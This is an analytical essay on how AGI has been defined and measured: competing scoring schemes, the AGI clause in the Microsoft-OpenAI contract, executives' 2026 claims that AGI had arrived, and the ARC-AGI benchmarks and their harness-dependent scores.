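| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

The 16 for GPT-5 is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. The true geometric mean is 0, but Fourati replaces every zero with about a millionth of full marks so that the formula works for all values of p. Fourati suggests treating this value as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no memory test is that sensitive. A value a thousand times smaller would cut the 16 to 8. The 24 depends less on the replacement and would fall only to about 22 with true zeros.

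A geometric mean is also too sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent on memory storage, its sum would have risen from 57 to 57.1 and its geometric mean from 0 to 39. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30 per cent on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its sum would be 60 and its geometric mean 54, so the first 1 per cent would have raised the geometric mean more than the next 29.

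The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within each domain, GPT-5's score for reasoning drops from 70 per cent to 19, and its score for auditory processing drops from 60 to about 1 because it got zero for rhythm, music and speech sounds. An auditory score that low is misleading, since a person who transcribes speech perfectly but has no sense of rhythm is not nearly deaf.

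In support of the new measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scores 24 on it, which is closer than 58 to the 10 to 18 per cent the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Fourati also notes that GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests are not in the same units, and a test-setter can lower scores by choosing harder questions.

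The choice of average affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it counts as AGI. No domain can score above 100 per cent, so the sum, the geometric mean and Fourati's measure all reach 100 only when every domain does. Below 100, the choice matters a good deal. A system could reach Khoja's mark of 95 with half marks for memory storage and full marks elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that a system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent. Anyone who wants to know what a system can't do needs the ten scores, and Fourati agrees that no single number can replace them.

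### Google DeepMind's two schemes

Google DeepMind's researchers have twice tried to measure AGI without combining the results into a single score. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade performance and breadth separately, and compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would judge its written English against people who are literate and fluent in English. They think the "Competent" level, the 50th percentile on most tasks, best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. Their September 2025 revision still listed that level as unachieved. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at the 99th percentile.

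The word "most" makes this standard more lenient than full marks in ten domains, since a system could fail some tasks completely and still pass. But Morris and colleagues also expect a general system to learn new skills. GPT-5 could learn a new task from examples within a conversation but kept nothing afterwards, and it is unclear whether this lack of memory would disqualify it under their scheme. A firm classification would need a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply.

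Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework replaces the levels with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would then report the percentage of those people the system beats.

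According to Kahn, a system would have to match the median person in all ten faculties to count as AGI. Burnell and colleagues come close to that rule but set no pass mark. They write that a system lagging behind people in any faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They think one that beats the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, but they do not call it AGI. They would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty.

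| | Levels of AGI (2023) | Ten-part score (2025) | Cognitive framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Adults who have the skill | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| How results combine | Level reached on most tasks | Sum of ten domains | Ten separate percentiles |
| Standard for AGI | 50th percentile | 100 per cent | None set |

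Because the framework requires strength in every faculty, strength in mathematics can't make up for a failure of memory, as it can when scores are added. But Burnell and colleagues illustrated the framework only with hypothetical systems, since good tests for several faculties didn't exist. In its announcement, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

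### Which people, and why people at all

Most British adults can't read Portuguese, so a system that correctly translated one in three clauses of a Portuguese contract into English would easily beat the median of a representative sample, but it would be useless to a law firm. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the system with people who have the skill. Todd gives the economic reason, which is that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than people chosen at random. A representative sample makes more sense for attention or memory, which everyone uses.

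Even a single person isn't a fixed standard for comparison. A reader commenting on Todd's post objects that an expert can do far more with mathematical software than with pencil and paper, and that the choice of tools and time seems arbitrary. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and machines the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but leaves open which tools to allow.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify the human standard by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a reason to base the list of abilities on people, but it doesn't explain why a machine should have all of them. A blind barrister would score zero for visual processing, and so at most 90 per cent if the ten scores were added and zero if they were combined as a geometric mean, yet nobody would doubt the barrister's general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues allow that a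 system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and that some human abilities may not matter in machines.

Todd has a better argument for the human level, based on its consequences. AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce. It might also do AI research and speed up its own development. This is a good reason to care about roughly the human range, but it doesn't favour the median over the 90th percentile, and it gives little reason to include musical judgement.

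### Human tests and chosen weights

A test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. Psychologists can use a vocabulary test as a sign of general ability because people who learn quickly tend to pick up more words from similar schooling. A language model has processed far more text than anyone could read, so its vocabulary mostly reflects its training data. Abilities may also group differently in machines than in people, since Ilić and Gignac did not find the same narrower abilities in language models' scores that are found in people's.

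Hendrycks and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They treat passing any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they want testers to try similar but different questions. Burnell and colleagues would keep the test questions private, vary their format and report how uncertain each result is. One source of that uncertainty, they say, is that a test may not isolate the faculty it is meant to. They also say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

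These precautions deal with memorised answers, but they don't show that a machine's abilities have the same structure as a person's. The definition doesn't require that. If AGI means being able to do what a well-educated adult can do, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory can serve as a checklist of abilities to test, however the machine works inside. The objection is more serious when Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, because that comparison assumes a machine's abilities depend on one another much as a person's do.

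Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 66 per cent, while doubling the three memory domains instead would lower it to 50. The weights within domains are odder, with planning worth one point in a hundred, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Speed gets ten points, but it depends partly on hardware, so faster chips could raise a model's score without any change to the model. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately for this reason.

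The two lists of ten also differ, though both draw on the psychology of human abilities. Mathematics is its own domain in the 2025 score, but in the 2026 framework it falls under both reasoning and problem solving. The framework lists attention and social cognition as separate faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains.

Aguilera Briones applied several such definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The ten-part score did not, because it requires the adult's whole range of abilities, not just success at many tasks. A definition has a usable meaning if people can use it to reject a popular claim for a stated reason. Informed people could mostly agree on whether a system had earned full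 marks, even if they argued over a few points for music or speed.

Combining ten scores into an exact total doesn't make AGI one capability. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The decathlon also combines ten results, and spectators can agree on who won, but sprinting and throwing a javelin remain different skills. Officials chose the events and the points for each. In people, the case for a single general intelligence rests on correlations between tests, and adding up a machine's scores can't provide that evidence.

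## The Microsoft-OpenAI contract that turned on AGI

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI, and by the end so did about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. The companies kept most of the contract secret, so outsiders know about it only from public announcements, press reports of leaked terms, and documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

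### A definition borrowed from a charter

OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory when it published its charter in April 2018. In it, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." and promises to try to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, typically one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

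In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In return it received a right to profits of up to $20 billion, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and a one-year exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, according to the court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In its announcement at the time, OpenAI offered Microsoft only "pre-AGI technologies", as quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

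The 2019 contract's definition of AGI became public seven years later, as an exhibit in Musk's trial. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) shows that the companies copied the charter's definition almost word for word, but changed "systems" to "a system". If both are read literally, a hundred specialised programs that each outperformed people at one trade might together meet the charter's definition, but not the contract's.

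The Information reports that OpenAI's board could move to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if it decided the technology could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy. If Microsoft had later disagreed with the board, it could presumably have sued, and a judge would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

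That would have been difficult. Suppose an economy has 60 manual workers who earn $25,000 each and 40 desk workers who earn $50,000 each. A program that outperforms every desk worker but can't lift a box outperforms 40 per cent of the workforce. But the desk workers earn $2 million of the $3.5 million paid in wages, so the program outperforms people at 57 per cent of the work measured by pay, and is AGI only by that measure. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also raises the problem of whether anyone could measure this before companies had put the system to work, or if laws had slowed its use.

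### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021, with a right to receive up to $12 billion, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest $10 billion more, with a right to receive up to $60 billion. That agreement reportedly also changed the test for AGI. In December 2024 The Information described documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the summary Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies didn't mention this test in their later announcements about the partnership.

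The figure seems to come from the investors' terms rather than from any theory of intelligence. Microsoft's three entitlements add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that give the same amount as the company's target return. The $60 billion part was due to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025. Two such increases would raise Microsoft's total to $118.4 billion, so if the test followed the investors' entitlements, the threshold for AGI rose every year without any change in the technology.

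The Decoder describes the profit target as an addition to the wording in OpenAI's charter, though some readers took the report to mean that the target had replaced OpenAI's definition of AGI.

The first system only designs drugs. It earns OpenAI $10 billion a year for ten years, but it can't plan a holiday or answer a customer's complaint. This is plausible because Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and people don't consider its advertising software AGI.

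The second system outperforms people at nearly every job, but rival companies release equally good systems within weeks and prices collapse. OpenAI hires out the equivalent of 50 million workers at $1,000 a year each, and each costs $980 a year to run. Its profit is 50 million × $20, or $1 billion a year, so it would take 100 years to make $100 billion.

| | Charter wording alone | Profit test alone | Both together |
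|---|---|---|---|
| Drug designer | Not AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| Cheap all-round worker | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI |

If both conditions applied, as "only when" suggests, a narrow program could not count as AGI however much profit it made. The profit test could only delay recognition of a system that met the charter's definition, which protected the investors from losing their rights before OpenAI could repay them. The result also depended partly on competition, since a general-purpose system that failed the test might pass if OpenAI had no competitors and could charge far more for it.

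A judge could apply a profit figure more easily than the phrase "most economically valuable work", because accountants can check profits. But the reported test required only the ability to generate those profits, so OpenAI could have relied on a forecast. Microsoft could have replied that OpenAI was losing money and, as The Decoder reports, expected no annual profit before 2029.

Accounts of what Microsoft stood to lose also conflict. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Musk's lawyer likewise said in court that the 2023 deal had extended Microsoft's access to AGI. But Goldman (2025) wrote in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that a declaration by the nonprofit's board would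 restrict Microsoft's access to future technology, and that Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause.

### The expert panel

The companies published clearer terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. Several rights and payments depended on the panel's decision.

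| Right or payment | Once OpenAI had AGI | Without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sharing of revenue with Microsoft | Agreement ends | Continues |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Ends | Lasts through 2030 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, and of its cloud service for developers using OpenAI's models | Ends | Continues |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Lasts through 2032 | Lasts through 2032 |
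| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | End | Continue |

The licence "now" included models developed after AGI, which suggests that at least some of Microsoft's earlier rights had not.

The revenue share, which Reuters put at about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, was the most valuable obligation for OpenAI to escape. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it for as long as possible. With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the announcement did not define AGI, name the panel's members, or explain how the companies would choose them or whether either company could appeal.

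The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complains that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision themselves. That is overstated, because an outside panel is a sensible way to settle a dispute between two interested parties. Builders and their clients often let an independent architect certify that a building is finished, but the architect has agreed drawings to compare it with. Without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would have anything similar.

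An executive's remark was not enough to trigger these terms. In late 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also claimed in 2026 that AGI had arrived. None of these statements was a declaration verified by the panel.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They again did not publish the definition. Microsoft's contract may not have been the only one that mentioned AGI. Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

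### Payments without AGI

Two months later the companies stopped tying their payments to AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April under which it will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue.

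The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause is dead. They are plainly right about the payments, since neither a declaration by OpenAI nor a finding by the panel would now change what OpenAI owes. But OpenAI didn't explain what happened to the panel or to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, so a smaller part of the contract may still depend on AGI.

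The day before, OpenAI had published new principles that gave AGI less prominence than the 2018 charter did, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter's definition remained on OpenAI's website.

### Could anyone have enforced it?

Before the amendment, Reuters predicted that such a vague clause, with so much money at stake, would almost inevitably lead to a dispute. It compared the clause to early catastrophe bonds, in which investors take on part of an insurer's losses from a hurricane or flood. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bond covered. Investors and insurers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs may promise an extra payment if the US regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

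On this view, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped AGI from their contract because nobody could have ruled on whether it had been achieved. The history gives this some support. The companies started with the charter's wording, reportedly added a sum of money, then added a panel, and ended with fixed dates and a cap. They would have had less need for these changes if the original definition had been easy to apply.

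But very large contracts do use vague terms. A company that agrees to buy another can usually withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. Lawyers rarely specify how large a loss is material, so judges in Delaware, where many of these disputes end up, have developed a demanding standard over a series of cases. The damage must be serious and last for years rather than months. In 2018 they let the healthcare company Fresenius abandon its purchase of the drug maker Akorn on this ground, the first such ruling in the state. Buyers and sellers still use the phrase because a list of every possible disaster would be long and still incomplete.

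The comparison shows that the AGI clause failed for reasons beyond its vagueness. Judges deciding whether a material adverse change has occurred can examine the target's earnings and consult earlier rulings, but no court had ever ruled on whether a machine was AGI. Vagueness was also a bigger problem in the AGI clause because OpenAI was trying to bring AGI about, whereas companies expect most sales to close without anyone invoking a material adverse change.

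Musk's trial did not clarify the definition either. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had broken promises to a donor, not whether it had built AGI. The Information calls AGI the elephant in the courtroom, since lawyers hardly discussed the concept directly even though OpenAI's mission was central to the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and limited what lawyers could tell them about the risks of AGI.

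The other explanation is that each company wanted to know what it would pay or receive. OpenAI gave "certainty" and "predictability" as reasons for the amendment. Companies often give flattering reasons for their deals, but these reasons fit the terms. The cap limits what OpenAI will pay, and the fixed period protects Microsoft from losing the income early. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and buyers would want to know whether a fifth of its revenue would keep going to Microsoft. The new freedom to use other cloud providers had obvious commercial value whatever AGI means.

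People drop clear conditions for the same reason. A farmer whose price depends on rainfall may prefer a fixed price to avoid depending on the weather, even though a gauge can measure rain to the millimetre. Likewise, Microsoft could have wanted to remove AGI from the contract even if everyone had agreed on a test for it.

The second explanation is better. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the panel only six months earlier and confirmed the process two months before the amendment, and there is no public sign that they asked it to decide anything. If the reported profit test was still in force, they also gave up a condition that accountants could largely have checked. The vagueness of AGI probably made the deal more urgent, because the companies did not know when AGI would arrive or whether they would agree that it had. The episode is therefore good evidence that the charter's one-line definition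 was a poor trigger for payments, but weak evidence that AGI is an incoherent goal.

### Altman's complaint about the word

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That August he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", and he has also called it "a very sloppy term". Goldman found the retreat striking, since the idea of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone, and suggested 10 per cent growth in the world economy as a better measure of success. But he was not a neutral judge, because Microsoft would have lost rights if OpenAI had achieved the milestone.

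Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, accuses Altman of disowning the term to avoid regulation. He compares Altman to a cocaine salesman who finds it unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Tegmark is guessing at Altman's motives, but there is more specific evidence that the contract influenced how OpenAI handled the concept. Goldman cites a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. OpenAI had a financial interest in whether AGI had been reached, which gave it a reason not to commit to a public scale.

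Altman can still be right about the term. The Decoder notes that in March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had stopped thinking of AGI as a single moment and now expected a succession of ever more useful systems, with the first AGI as "just one point" among them. A word for part of a gradual process can be useful for planning but bad for setting a date. For example, people save for middle age and doctors study it, but pension schemes start paying at a specific birthday because a rule based on "middle age" would lead to legal disputes over when it begins.

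Altman still uses AGI for planning. After the February 2026 funding round, he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that end when it arrives.

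## The 2026 declarations that AGI had arrived

On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said more or less that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, so the announcement didn't change what anyone owed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had made the claim in March and repeated it three days after Brockman.

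### What they said

In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether an AI could, perhaps within five to twenty years, start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." Kahn makes clear that this definition of AGI was Fridman's, though *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) credits it to Huang. Huang then made the definition easier to meet by noting that Fridman "didn't say forever", so the company could lose its value again. He also told Fridman that the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia were zero.

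Fridman's definition is far narrower than most, since building a successful company may not take the whole range of human abilities, but it is clear enough to check. The March claim had little evidence behind it. Huang pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, which shows that people want agents but not that an agent has built a company. Six months later Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that until someone sees a billion-dollar business built by one person with a model, or by an agent alone, "it's a hypothetical".

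Brockman hedged more. At a briefing, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account Siegler quotes. Before the release, he had told an interviewer that AGI was "this blurry thing" and that he thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

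Reports conflict over whether Brockman used a definition of AGI. The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, found none, but The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society is probably right, because he gave no definition in the long interview, and The Next Web's launch-day report includes the phrase as background without attributing it to him. The phrase would have clarified little anyway. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it means, what the systems must be smarter at, and with what tools.

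Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he said computer use could mark the start of the AGI era (Fortune, 2026). In the Stratechery interview, he explained that engineers have had to write a special connector for each program they want a model to operate, and many programs don't allow one. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program. This is a serious argument that such a model has breadth, but a weaker argument that it is competent, since OpenAI reported that Astra scored only 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

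Huang declared without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". On an earnings call shortly before, according to TechSpot (2026), Huang had dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone that AI had already reached for certain tasks, though general intelligence limited to certain tasks is close to a contradiction.

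| Speaker | Claim | Definition | What the speaker's company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, March | "We've achieved AGI" | Fridman's: an AI builds a company worth $1 billion | Chips for training and running AI |
| Brockman, 3 September | "Welcome to the AGI era" | None, though he stressed computer use | Astra, to subscribers and developers |
| Huang, 6 September | "AGI has arrived" | None | The chips that OpenAI used to train Astra |

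### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Neither man offered a test in September, but Brockman announced on launch day that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it had scored close to the maximum. The test is the latest in a series that François Chollet began in 2019.

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one needed 10,000 hours of practice and the other 100. They have the same skill, but the quicker learner has shown more intelligence. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself may therefore have great skill but little intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, similarly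 defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

A test of this kind must use tasks that nobody can prepare for by memorising answers. In one of ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles, for example, the hidden rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent and together solved every one. Language models scored close to zero for years, until OpenAI's o3 reached about 76 per cent in December 2024, or 88 per cent with far more computing power.

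ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same type, in which several rules interact or a rule depends on context. At least two untrained members of the public solved each task. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a system that wastes many actions before reaching a solution scores badly. Leading models could hardly play at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent.

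ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. With the setup that produced the higher score, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline comes from roughly 500 members of the public and is the median number of actions among those who finished the level. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that they no longer do.

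### Why Astra has two scores

A language model needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. The two scores come from different harnesses.

ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard harness simple so that models from different companies play under the same conditions. Between moves, the model keeps the notes it chose to write but loses the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised this in July, when the harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every turn. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3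 to 38.3 per cent.

ARC Prize now tests models both ways. It ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Only notes carried forward | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

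The two published scores are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6. Extra effort made almost no difference when the harness preserved Astra's reasoning, but the score depended heavily on effort when it didn't, probably because Astra spent much of its thinking recovering what it had already worked out. Preserving the reasoning also halved the amount of text the model processed on games it solved both with and without preserved reasoning.

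The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the wrong conclusion from this. The same network plays in both cases, and the second harness contains no information about the games. A change of harness also cannot explain the rise from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7, because both models got those scores with ARC Prize's own harness. The human testers could remember their recent thoughts, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one for comparing Astra with people. It also reflects how OpenAI sets up its own products.

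The lower score is the better one for comparing models, and it reflects a weakness in Astra, which could write down anything but often left what it needed out of its notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Even 62.7 per cent isn't obviously below the human level, though. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, because most people are less efficient than the baseline or fail to finish. But OpenAI is an interested party, and Astra was tested on different games.

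Neither score covers everything in Chollet's definition. ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience of a game a player needs, but that count leaves out the enormous amount of text Astra was trained on beforehand. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to take in the whole internet first, and would learn better than people after reading far less. A system that uses few actions can also be expensive to run. Astra's run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. Even if Astra's total were spread over a hundred games, it would be more than ten times as much per game.

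When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that saturating them would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after Astra's results it repeated that it was not claiming the model was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

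Passing ARC-AGI-3 was never enough to show that a system is AGI, so ARC Prize isn't moving the goalposts by planning a harder benchmark. If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, a system that can't learn a simple game isn't AGI, but one that can might still fail to learn many other skills. ARC-AGI-3 gave good grounds for denying that GPT-5.5 was AGI. It now gives little reason to deny that Astra is, and ARC Prize was right to conclude no more than that.

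### Older tests and a bet on ten tasks

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades, after noting that none is generally accepted. Some are old thought experiments, such as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test it must take a university course alongside people, and in Nils Nilsson's employment test it must do the jobs people are paid for. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models' results on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

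These tests differ in what they count as part of AGI. Astra has no body, so it can't take the coffee test, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their ten-part score. The benchmark results are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped convert it into a form that a computer could check. The vaguer claim that OpenAI has entered an "AGI era" is easier to defend because its supporters can perhaps cite both achievements, while people who claim that *Astra* is AGI can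 cite only the conversion.

A more demanding list comes from a bet. On 30 December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sorts the tasks by the kind of person who could do them.

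| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and explain the plot; do much the same for a new novel; write short, accurate biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most accomplished people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize; turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check |

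The rules sensibly exclude a collection of ten separate specialised programs but allow some tailoring to each task, using around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides. The film task has an advantage over many benchmarks because nobody can publish the answers for a film that hasn't come out yet.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That claim already depended on a strict reading of the tasks, because Astra had quickly learned the new video games in ARC-AGI-3, though these are much simpler than commercial games. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended.

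On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. This is surely a discovery of the calibre that Marcus and Brundage had in mind, but they asked for "little or no human involvement". Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so the judges would need to know how much he contributed. The separate proof-conversion task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

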